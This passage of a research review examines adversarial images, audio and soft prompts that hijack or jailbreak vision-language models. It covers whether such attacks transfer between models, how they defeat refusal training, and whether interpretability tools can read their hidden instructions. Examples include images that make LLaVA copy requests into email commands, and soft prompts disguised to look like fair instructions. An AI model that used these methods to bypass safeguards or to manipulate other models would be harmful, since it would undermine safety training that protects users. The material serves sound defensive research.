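People can also understand more of a distorted sound than they can write down. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used commands that an older speech recogniser could transcribe but that listeners in earlier tests had heard as meaningless noise. Listeners in the new study could still tell these commands from the same clips played backwards, finish common phrases and solve simple sums. However, the commands were synthesised speech with many audible cues removed, so they contained words from the start, while noise optimised against a language model may not contain any. A similar test could use the recordings of Gupta and colleagues, with listeners matching each noise to one of several transcripts.

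None of these studies tested whether a hidden pattern can give a person an instruction. They concern what people see or hear, so they are more relevant to content attacks than to attacks that change how a model behaves.

### Why the size of the perturbation matters

Small perturbations in attacks on image classifiers seem to exploit shared content less often than larger ones do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, then ran the perturbed images through four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If a perturbation hardly changed the other networks' predictions, they treated it as a bug in the attacked network. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful perturbations were classed as bugs. The share dropped to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

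They also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed pictures. Standard perturbations kept their effect 95.1% of the time, while those designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time. This supports Bailey and colleagues' explanation for the words in their moving patches, which is that a perturbation that has to survive changes in position is more likely to use features the model recognises anywhere.

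Hidden content is therefore a good explanation for many large, robust or transferable perturbations. It accounts for the words in moving patches and, less certainly, for the hostile speech that Whisper transcribed from audible noise. It may also explain why content attacks can work on closed models that the attacker cannot inspect.

The explanation is much weaker for small perturbations, such as the inaudible ones that left Whisper's transcript unchanged. They could contain content too faint for Whisper's decoder to detect, but the attack's success alone would not show that it is there.

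The thresholds Crawford and colleagues found may not apply to language models. On CIFAR-10, nearly all perturbations of 8/255 affected other networks of the same design. By contrast, Bailey and colleagues' hijacks never transferred between LLaVA and BLIP-2, which have different designs. A perturbation can therefore be large enough to control one vision-language model reliably without containing anything that another recognises.

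## The view that the input exploits accidents of one model

An image that controls one model but has no effect on another may depend on details of the first model's weights that nobody designed and no other model shares. If so, image hijacks are evidence about the quirks of LLaVA or Qwen, but provide little evidence about whether language models in general can be controlled without words. The main support for this view is that behaviour attacks transfer poorly between models.

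### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) reported the largest test of transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests its safety training should lead it to refuse. The researchers had good reason to expect transfer, because perturbations often transfer between image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues had found text strings, optimised on open language models, that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

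Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built by joining six language models to three sets of image encoders. Many of the models differed in only one or two known respects, so the researchers could test whether sharing an image encoder or a language model helped an attack transfer. They optimised each image to make harmful answers to many requests more probable. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then rated the replies to new requests for harmfulness and usefulness to a wrongdoer, so nonsense did not count as success.

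They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did whether the language model had undergone safety training.

A common way to improve transfer is to optimise against several models at once. In one study, researchers made three images, each optimised against a different group of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached about the same final loss.

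Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. They estimate that an attack choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings to search. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^2,000,000 images. Gradient descent may find an image that exploits a separate weakness in each of the eight models, and nothing in the process favours a weakness that a ninth model would share.

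In a similar experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained one image on both LLaVA-13B and InstructBLIP. It produced their chosen sentence in 99.8% of trials on LLaVA-13B and 80.6% on InstructBLIP. They concluded that the two models have shared weaknesses, but here too the image could have combined two unrelated attacks. The image never produced the sentence on a third model, BLIP-2.

Only exact matches counted as successes, so the 0% does not reflect a small effect. During training, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, the probability of a typical target token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce a whole sentence.

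A lenient definition of success can make jailbreaks seem to transfer between models more often than they do. Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that worked on other models, but they counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published prompts without the image, it wrote nearly the same harmful reply.

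### How similar the models have to be

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer should be easier. They took four models that started from the same image encoder, language model and random projector weights. One was trained on a standard dataset and the other three on that dataset plus additional material. An image made for the first model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

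They also made an image to attack a model that had completed one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. The effect faded as training went on. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not much higher than the roughly 30% without an attack.

An image made for a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model trained in two stages, even though both began with identical weights. One-stage training trains the projector and the language model together from the start, while two-stage training first trains the projector alone and then trains both. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage in effect gives the joint training a different projector to start from. They take this as a strong sign that transfer depends on how the image encoder's output enters the language model.

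The researchers did achieve strong transfer by attacking eight of these near-identical models together. The images worked almost as well as possible on a ninth, unless the ninth was the two-stage model, so a hijack does not depend on the exact value of every weight. Schlarmann and Hein similarly found that their images kept working on two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL. An attack on a popular open model may therefore threaten many products built from it.

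Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they say a more sophisticated method might have done better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues used one open model to make a single image that also raised compliance with harmful requests on several others. Their transferable images contained text-like shapes, and images made without the constraints that produced those shapes transferred much less well. The result is therefore at least as good evidence that the images work through hidden content as that they work through a general route without words. Poor transfer remains common, and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main limitations of existing attacks.

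### Models that turn images into tokens

If the projector prevents transfer, attacks might transfer better between models without one. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Chameleon, a family of models that Meta trained on text and images from the start. Chameleon encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and rounds each to the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the picture becomes a sequence of discrete tokens, like text.

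Because this rounding blocks the gradient, the researchers replaced it with a small trained network when computing the attack. They optimised an image on ten harmful requests and tested it on 80 others, and did the same with a string of text. These are the shares of requests that drew unsafe replies:

| Attack, optimised on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
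| None | 2.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Image | 72.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Text | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The image's apparent gain on LLaVA-1.6, from 8.8% to 10.0%, is one request out of 80. Text transferred much better, though not reliably, since a string optimised on 20 requests instead of ten scored only 7.5%. The result for Chameleon-30B is less informative because it may reflect the model's general tendency to refuse. That model refused 98.8% of requests without any attack and resisted the text almost as well as the image.

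Even the attack on Chameleon-7B depended on the replacement network. When the researchers made a separate image for each request, 70.0% of the images worked with that network in place, but none worked after they restored the model's own rounding step. Restoring that step changed how the language model received the image but not the model's weights. A different replacement network produced images that still worked on 47.5% of requests with normal rounding, but these images worked 0% of the time on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% of the time on LLaVA-1.6.

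### Two networks that compute the same function

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), which Schaeffer co-wrote, offers a mathematical explanation for these failures. It distinguishes between changing a model's input data and changing the vectors the model uses to represent that data.

Suppose a simple network represents an input x as a vector φ(x) of H numbers. It then computes its output as a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights given by a vector w called the readout:

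f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now take a matrix Q that rotates vectors without changing their length, and build a second network with

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The rotations cancel:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, although their internal vectors point in different directions.

An attacker who changes the input from x to x + d makes both networks output f(x + d), so the attack transfers exactly. An attacker might instead add a vector δ directly to the internal representation. This changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second network's output by

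w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ)

If δ can have a length of at most ε, the attacker does best by pointing it along w, because the output is most sensitive to changes in that direction. The first network's output then changes by ε‖w‖. The fraction of this change that carries over to the second network is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version Qw. It equals 1 only if the rotation leaves w pointing the same way, however much it changes other directions.

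If Q is a random rotation, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Its average is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2 / (πH))

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the formula gives 0.0125, so on average about 1.2% of the attack's effect carries over, in either direction. The chance that even a tenth carries over is less than three in a billion.

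The same algebra shows that the second network is no safer than the first, though an attacker has to use a different vector. Adding Q⁻¹δ instead of δ changes the second network's output by w̃ · (Q⁻¹δ) = w · δ, which is the change δ causes in the first network.

### Applying the argument to images

Models share text as data, and each one converts a word such as "ignore" into its own vector, so an attack made of words is converted separately by every model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that images behave differently because each vision-language model has its own projector. The same perturbation then produces vectors that are nearly at right angles in different models, much as if the attacker had changed the representations directly.

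The two-network argument can't explain on its own why image hijacks fail to transfer, because pixels are also data. If two vision-language models computed the same function from pixels to words, a hijack would transfer perfectly between them, however different their projectors were. So the models must also respond differently to the same altered pixels. This is plausible, since training encourages models to describe ordinary photographs in similar ways but does little to make their responses to optimised noise similar.

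The argument applies more directly to soft prompts, which enter the model as vectors from the start. The researchers made soft prompts of 80 vectors to jailbreak language models, then tried them on independently developed models with vectors of the same length. Across the eight models compared, the soft prompts almost always failed on models other than the one attacked. However, the experiment is not a clean test of transfer, because the attacks were unstable even on the original models, where success depended heavily on the random starting point.

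The results for image classifiers are clearer. Universal pixel perturbations made to attack one classifier were about as effective on others, or slightly less effective. Perturbations added to a classifier's internal vectors, at any layer tested, worked on that classifier but not on others with the same design. The researchers also optimised text strings on eight pairs of vision-language models, and each string transferred to other vision-language models, though the success rate varied.

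### When the representations line up

The theory predicts that attacks on representations transfer between models that represent things in the same directions. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 closely related models including the original. When any two of these models received the same text, their internal vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between the related models, often with no loss of success.

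A second measure compares how models arrange a set of texts relative to one another, ignoring any overall rotation. Some independent models had a similarity of 0.99 on this measure. Two models can therefore arrange information in much the same way but along different axes, as the networks in the theory do. A shared arrangement does not seem to be enough for a soft prompt to transfer.

The evidence from vision-language models is harder to interpret. The researchers fed 100 small photographs to pairs of models and compared the visual tokens just after the projector. No pair had similar vectors at that point. By the language model's final layer, the vectors for the same photographs had become very similar in pairs that shared a language model. The researchers then optimised a perturbation of the visual tokens after the projector, and it transferred to other models. This seems to contradict the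 theory, because the perturbation entered where the models' representations were least alike.

The contradiction disappears if the language models share an origin. The low similarity after the projector shows that different projectors turn the same photograph into different vectors. But a perturbation added after the projector bypasses that step, so its effect on each model depends on how the language model responds to it. Two language models will probably respond in the same way if they began as the same model. In terms of the theory, the projectors may differ by a large rotation while the language models hardly differ.

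This interpretation also fits the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that sharing a language model did not help images transfer, since the images still passed through different projectors. But it would not explain transfer between unrelated language models, where the soft prompts had failed. A perturbation added after the projector is a soft prompt, and there may be no image that produces it. Its success therefore does not show that an attacker could make a transferable image in the same way.

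### Text attacks and shared representations

Research on text supports the link between model similarity and transfer, but challenges the idea that successful attacks exploit accidents. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 10,329 manipulative prompts on 20 open language models. They measured how similar two models were by how much the models agreed on which harmless prompts were closest to one another. This measure ignores rotations, which suits text because each model converts words into vectors along its own axes.

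Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, though they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar ones. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator became more effective on the other model. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a more basic flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training.

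If the same holds for images, image hijacks may fail to transfer because of how developers currently build vision-language models. Hijacks might transfer more easily if developers used the same encoder and projector, or trained different projectors to produce matching vectors. A hijack that looks like an accident of one model today could then become a general attack, even though its effect on the original model hadn't changed.

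### Control can be both model-specific and wordless

Failure to transfer does not show whether a vector has a meaning in words. Even the embedding of an ordinary word is usually specific to one model. The two-network argument suggests that the vectors for "answer in Spanish" would probably have no useful effect if copied from one language model into an unrelated one, even though their meaning in the first model is clear. The sentence itself transfers because each model looks up its own vectors for the words.

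An attack can consist entirely of text and still depend on the quirks of particular models. A later version of Angell and colleagues' study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that text prompts that ask a model to play a character transfer far more often than those written in cipher. The researchers attribute the difference to the cipher prompts' reliance on such quirks, although some models may simply be unable to decode the cipher.

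Poor transfer between models is weak evidence against the view that an adversarial image acts as a prompt with no text equivalent, since such a prompt could work in only one model. It is stronger evidence against the view that the image contains hidden words or objects that other models would recognise, because those models should respond to them too. However, an image could still carry a message that only one model's encoder can detect.

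The image that made LLaVA copy each user's request into an email command consistently affected how the model used new text. This control may depend on one set of weights, but it is more than a random error. The failures to transfer show only that attackers have not found a single wordless input that works on every model, so they don't rule out wordless control of one model.

A stronger version of the accident view would hold that the input does not act as an instruction even in the model it was made for. Some results fit this better than LLaVA's copying does. For example, the altered recordings that Cheng and colleagues used to prolong replies seem to have interfered with how the model ends a reply, without acting as an instruction to give a longer one.

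Transfer tests can't distinguish an unusual instruction from this kind of interference, because both may depend on one model's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a more direct test, checking whether image and text attacks produce the same distribution of outputs and use the same internal circuits. If a hijack activated the circuits that normally carry out a typed instruction, it would be acting as an instruction in that model, even if it worked in no other model.

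## Can the controlling embeddings be read as words?

If an adversarial image carries hidden words, a tool that translates visual tokens into text should be able to find them. If the image works as a prompt with no text equivalent, or exploits an accident of one model's weights, the tool should return nothing that explains the model's behaviour. Several such tools exist, but researchers have developed and tested them mostly on ordinary inputs and rarely used them on adversarial ones.

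### How the tools look up words

Krojer and colleagues describe the standard tools as variants of one procedure. The researcher starts with a list of candidate descriptions, each paired with a reference vector, scores how closely each vector matches the embedding, and takes the best-scoring descriptions as the reading. The tools differ mainly in where the reference vectors come from.

Nearest-vocabulary lookup takes them from the table that turns typed tokens into embeddings. The logit lens takes them from the other end of the model, where an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Normally the model does this only after its last layer. The logit lens does it early, with a vector h from any layer:

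p = softmax( W · norm(h) )

W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model does before producing output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result approximates what the model would output if it stopped computing at that layer.

The logit lens therefore tends to return the next word instead of what the token currently represents. Krojer and colleagues gave a model a picture containing printed words. For one visual token, their tool, LatentLens, returned the printed word "couch", while the logit lens returned possible next words such as "potato".

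LatentLens takes its reference vectors from the words in its three million captions. Krojer and colleagues stored vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry in each layer. A visual token can match a vector from any of these layers, and each match comes with the caption that produced the vector, such as "large tower with clocks".

### What LatentLens found in ordinary images

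To compare the tools, Krojer and colleagues showed GPT-5 a picture with one patch outlined, along with the five words that best matched the patch's visual token. The token counted as interpretable if at least one word described the patch, something elsewhere in the picture or a related idea, which is a lenient standard. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' majority judgement in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

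The logit lens made 24% of visual tokens interpretable on average, compared with 32% for nearest-vocabulary lookup and 68% for LatentLens. It did worst in the early layers, where vectors are least like the model's output.

The matches also help explain why nearest-vocabulary lookup misses so much. Visual tokens entering the language model mostly resembled the vectors that words have after several layers, often at layer 8 or 16. A visual token can therefore be close to a word's meaning in context but far from every entry in the vocabulary table.

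The readability of the tokens depended on the task the projector was trained for. In one test, the researchers trained a projector to help a model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, rather than to write captions. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72.3% to about 38%, and the words that still matched were generic ones such as "upper" and "background". An attacker's optimisation does not reward accurate description either, so adversarial tokens may be hard to read for the same reason.

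### When the tool is at fault

LatentLens originally made only 33–35% of visual tokens interpretable in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low figures to the tool rather than to a less word-like way of representing images. A few reference vectors were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. Once the team put every dimension of the vectors on a common scale, roughly 50–80% of visual tokens were interpretable at every layer.

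A different tool had already succeeded on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that a model uses to read printed text. (An attention head carries information from one position in the input to another.) The researchers placed random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and identified the heads that most strongly promoted the right word. Disabling the top-scoring 10% of heads destroyed the model's ability to transcribe. When the researchers forced the same heads to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers".

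They then combined these heads' weights into a single matrix and applied it to each vector before using the logit lens. This "verbalization lens" can read visual tokens as they enter the language model. It scored 40.5 percentage points higher than the original LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and about the same on the other models.

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the readings pick out. They applied the matrix in reverse to find the directions for "ant" and "iPod", then removed the "ant" direction from a picture's internal vectors and added the "iPod" direction. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem. Krojer and colleagues had not tested whether LatentLens readings affect what a model does.

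No published study appears to have applied LatentLens or the verbalization lens to adversarial images. LatentLens would probably need a new set of reference texts first, because its current ones are captions that describe things in photographs. Nouns make up almost half of its matches, and the captions would offer few good matches for a visual token that carried an instruction such as "reply in Spanish".

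### Translating activations into sentences

Some newer tools generate a description of a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing input, instead of looking one up. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activation oracle, a lightly retrained copy of a model that answers typed questions about an activation placed in its prompt. Its training includes questions about hidden system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. A researcher studying an image hijack would similarly want to ask what instruction the model is following.

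Activation oracles' answers are not yet dependable. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), even improved oracles often make things up. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points to the opposite error, in which the oracle fails to report a concept that the activation contains.

A second kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder, also measures how much of an activation its description captures. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other turns the text back into a vector R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, and the score is

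1 − average ‖h − R(z)‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means it allows a perfect reconstruction. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so even for ordinary text, translating the activation into words lost some of its information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could also change a model's output by editing a description of its activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones and converted both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme in about half the attempts.

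The descriptions often contain false details, though they usually get the theme right. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training does not make the false claims less frequent. This matters for adversarial images because a researcher would want to distinguish a real hidden instruction from an invented one.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between two activations, which could be used to compare a photograph before and after an attack. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tools on activations from text, taken from a middle-to-late layer, so a poor reconstruction of a visual token might only mean that the tool was not trained on anything like it. Nobody appears to have tried these tools on an image hijack.

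### Soft prompts that decode to the wrong text

Even a clear, fluent reading can be wrong about what an embedding does. To train soft prompts whose nearest vocabulary items spelled out an unrelated text, Khashabi and colleagues minimised

ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

Here p is the soft prompt, and ℓ(p) is the model's loss on the task with that prompt. E(t) is the sequence of ordinary embeddings for the chosen text t, L is the number of tokens in t, and γ sets how strongly the soft prompt is pulled towards E(t). Each search began at E(t).

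The researchers used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. They tested the soft prompts on five classification tasks with a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters:

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two categories | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
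| Film reviews, five categories | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Making the prompts decode to irrelevant text reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. Prompts made to decode to a correct description of the task did no better, and the average relative loss was about 1.5% in both cases.

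This is possible because each word has a region of the embedding space around it, and any vector in that region decodes to the word. Moving a vector within its region changes the model's input but not the word it decodes to, so gradient descent can find a useful prompt without leaving the regions of the chosen words. The loss in performance was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest on the simpler film-review task. Very short texts were harder to imitate, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

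A nearest-vocabulary reading therefore shows which words an embedding is near, but not how it affects the model. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could sell a soft prompt that makes a model discriminate when ranking job applicants, even though the prompt's nearest words describe a fair procedure. An attacker might try to disguise an adversarial image in the same way, but this would probably be harder, since the attacker controls only the pixels and Bailey and colleagues had little success pushing visual tokens towards the embeddings of a sentence.

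These soft prompts were built to mislead, so the experiment does not show that readings are usually wrong. Some of the printed examples contain traces of the real task. In a soft prompt for judging film reviews, "passive sheep" turned into "terrible sheep", and in one for sorting news, the word "Category" appeared in the middle of an unrelated instruction. The experiment also tested only nearest-vocabulary lookup, and a tool that compares embeddings with words in context might be harder to fool.

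### The logit lens on attacked images

Researchers have used the logit lens on attacked images, but they mostly saw the answer the model was about to give. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared MiniGPT-4's internal vectors before and after altering an image to make the model comply with harmful requests. They chose examples in which the model refused all five times with the original image and complied all five times with the altered one. The most probable tokens included "sorry" with the original image, while words such as "steps" appeared with the altered one and rose in the ranking in later layers.

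This shows the model moving from a refusal towards an answer, which was already clear from its replies. A typed instruction, a hidden sentence and an accidental disruption of the refusal mechanism could all produce this change. To tell these causes apart, Xu and colleagues would have had to read the visual tokens before the model began to form a reply.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that carry out intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. When the attack was a piece of text placed before a question, some of its tokens appeared among the decoded reasoning vectors, and text containing large numbers often led to more numerical tokens there. Decoding can therefore recover parts of an attack, at least when the attack began as words.

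### Looking for a coconut

Arokiaraj and colleagues also tracked the target word through Qwen2.5-VL-7B in their attack on 200 photographs. The target caption was "A coconut.", which fitted none of the categories in their collection. Because this is a content attack, "coconut" is an obvious word to look for in the visual tokens.

They used the logit lens to rank "coconut" among the 152,064 vocabulary entries, where rank 1 would be the most probable token. The average ranks below compare each group's original photographs with the attacked versions:

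| Outcome | Photographs measured | Rank after the projector | Rank at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used the target word | 38 | 14,438 → 8,714 | 18,978 → 15,224 |
| First-stage loss was low, but the word never appeared | 9 | 12,532 → 10,258 | 20,404 → 17,172 |
| First-stage loss stayed high | 50 of 153 | 12,190 → 8,571 | 18,207 → 19,787 |

Even when the attack worked, thousands of other tokens ranked above "coconut", so someone who looked only at the top few words would have had no hint of the target. Its rank after the projector was also nearly the same for successful attacks as for photographs where the loss had stayed high, so the rank would not have shown which images could control the model.

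The projector's output may still have contained information about the outcome in another form. A simple classifier trained on it distinguished successful attacks from resistant photographs with a score of 0.858, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Arokiaraj and colleagues warn that the result is partly circular, because they defined the groups using a loss computed from the same vectors.

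They conclude that the language model amplifies the altered signal in susceptible photographs and suppresses it in resistant ones. The figures only partly support this. In the resistant photographs, "coconut" fell below its original rank by the final layer. But in the susceptible ones, the attack's effect shrank from 5,724 places after the projector to 3,754 at the end, which is hard to call amplification. In the nine photographs where the word never appeared, the effect grew.

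Another result looks like a measurement error. When the researchers supplied the caption's first word, "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next token for every photograph, original or attacked. They call this an architectural constant of the model. But the model's predictions after "A" should depend on whether the picture shows a bird or a truck, so the rank of "coconut" should shift at least slightly. An identical rank across 200 varied photographs suggests that the calculation left out the picture.

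The figure also conflicts with the paper's statement that the attack can bring the loss on the full caption close to zero. A token ranked 3,488th can have a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, because every token above it is at least as probable. Its loss is at least ln 3,488, or about 8.2, so the average loss over the caption's three tokens could not fall below 2.7.

The layer-by-layer ranks came from a separate measurement, so they may still be valid. But they cover only one model and one target word, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers even on ordinary images. The study provides stronger evidence that this tool can miss an attack's content than that the content can't be put into words.

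### Replacing the embeddings with words

A more direct test is to replace the controlling visual tokens with the words that a tool finds in them. If the control disappears, the words left out something it depended on. The test would also expose the misleading readings that Khashabi and colleagues constructed, because replacing one of their soft prompts with its nearest words would leave only irrelevant text.

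Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, ran something close to this test, although their aim was to produce text attacks. They made an image that got a version of MiniGPT-4 to comply with harmful requests, converted its visual tokens into nearby vocabulary items, and gave the resulting text to LLaMA 2, the language model inside MiniGPT-4. These are the success rates on 100 requests not used to make the image:

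| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The image | 93% |
| Text made from the single nearest item at each position | 30% |
| One text made from randomly chosen nearby items | 33.8% |
| Any of 5 such random texts | 86% |
| Any of 20 such random texts | 93% |

The matching figures of 93% might suggest that the words captured the image's whole effect. But the image had one attempt at each request, while the texts had 20. If each text independently had a 33.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would work is

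1 − (1 − 0.338)⁵ ≈ 0.87

This is almost exactly the 86% that Niu and colleagues observed, so repeated attempts can account for most of the improvement. In a fair comparison of one image with one text, about two-thirds of the effect disappeared.

Even the remaining third is hard to interpret. Niu and colleagues did not try random words from the whole vocabulary, which would have shown how often meaningless text gets LLaMA 2 to comply. Strings from two other automated methods never worked in the same comparison, so strange text alone was not enough. But many different inputs can stop a model from refusing, so an image and a text could both do it without having anything else in common. Niu and colleagues also counted successes leniently, which Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and this adds to the uncertainty.

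A follow-up, *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking via Multimodal-LLM Jailbreak* (2024), argues that embeddings produced by an image encoder convert into words more accurately than freely optimised soft prompts. As evidence, it reports an average cosine similarity of 5.02, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

No one appears to have run the replacement test on a more specific behaviour. Good candidates are the images that made LLaVA copy a user's request into an email command, or those that made Qwen3-VL recommend a particular stock when asked. Random words would almost never produce either behaviour, so a success would be strong evidence that the reading had captured the instruction. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proposes a defence that finds and suppresses the visual tokens carrying an injected instruction, and the same method might help choose which tokens to replace.

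The test would also need to include ordinary photographs, with their visual tokens replaced by words in the same way. If the model could no longer say what a photograph shows, the tool would be too crude to support any conclusion about the attack. If the model could still describe ordinary photographs but the hijacks no longer controlled it, the control would probably lie in something the tool leaves out.

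Even then, a different tool might find better words. A positive result would be easier to interpret. Suppose researchers took the image that made LLaVA answer in Spanish when a typed instruction failed, and found words in the image's visual tokens that worked just as well when typed. The image would have a text equivalent, even if the words made no sense to a Spanish speaker.

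## How much can such inputs control, compared with text?

Text might have to take up much more of a model's input than an adversarial image to have the same effect. Comparing the two requires a measure of how much output an input can determine. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, counted how many tokens of arbitrary text an attacker can force a model to produce by changing a single embedding.

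### Output tokens per embedding

Fort attacked text-only language models and changed their embeddings directly, without an image, encoder or projector. In each trial, he drew one random sequence of tokens as the context and another as the target. He then added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first *a* context tokens and optimized it by gradient descent to make the target more probable. A trial succeeded only if the model produced the whole target when it picked its most probable token at every step. Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the attacked embeddings were in effect a soft prompt.

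Longer targets are harder to force. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which half the attacks succeed, and found that it grows in proportion to the number of attacked embeddings:

t_max = κa

Here κ is the number of output tokens that one embedding can control. κ was about 128 in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, so eight embeddings could control roughly 1,000 tokens.

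An attacker who could change only half the numbers in each embedding controlled about half as many tokens. If one perturbation had to produce several unrelated targets, each after a different context, the targets had to be shorter in proportion to their number. The distance between the attacked embedding and the target mattered less. In Pythia-70M, a smaller model, the number of output tokens controlled per embedding (κ) did not fall noticeably until the distance exceeded about 100 tokens, and it was still about eight at 2,000 tokens.

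### Input bits per output bit

Fort explains κ by counting bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V entries takes log₂V bits. An embedding consists of d numbers stored with p bits each, so an attacker who sets all of them controls dp bits. If it takes χ bits of input to determine one bit of output, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂V)

With d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, the attacker controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and each output token takes about 15.6 bits. (Fort's paper gives the number of possible embeddings as 2²⁰⁴⁸, but it should be 2⁸¹⁹².) If χ = 20, the formula gives κ = 8,192 / (20 × 15.6), or about 26 output tokens per attacked position. Fort measured 24.2 in Pythia-70M, which has embeddings of this size.

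His summary puts χ at about 16 to 25 bits. That describes the Pythia models well, but not all the others:

| Model | Numbers per embedding (d) | Output tokens per embedding (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
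| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

χ varies between models. Phi-1's embeddings are as large as Pythia-1.4B's, but an attacker controls only a third as many tokens with each Phi-1 embedding. If χ were constant, κ would depend only on embedding size, because the models' vocabularies are nearly equal in size.

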